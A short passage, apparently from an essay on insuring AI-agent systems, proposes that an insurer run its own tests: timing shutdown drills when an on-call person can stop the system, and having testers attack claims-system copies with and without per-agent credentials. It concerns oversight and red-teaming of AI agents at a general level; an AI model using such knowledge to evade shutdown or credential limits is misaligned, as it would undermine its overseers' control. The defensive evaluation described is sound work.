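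The insurer can get better evidence about individual practices from its own tests. It could time a shutdown drill before and after giving the person on call authority to stop the system. It could also have testers attack two copies of the claims system, one with separate credentials for each agent and one without, and compare the largest loss they can cause. These tests would show which of the auditor's records correspond to a reduction in what an attacker can do, but not that the company will suffer fewer breaches.
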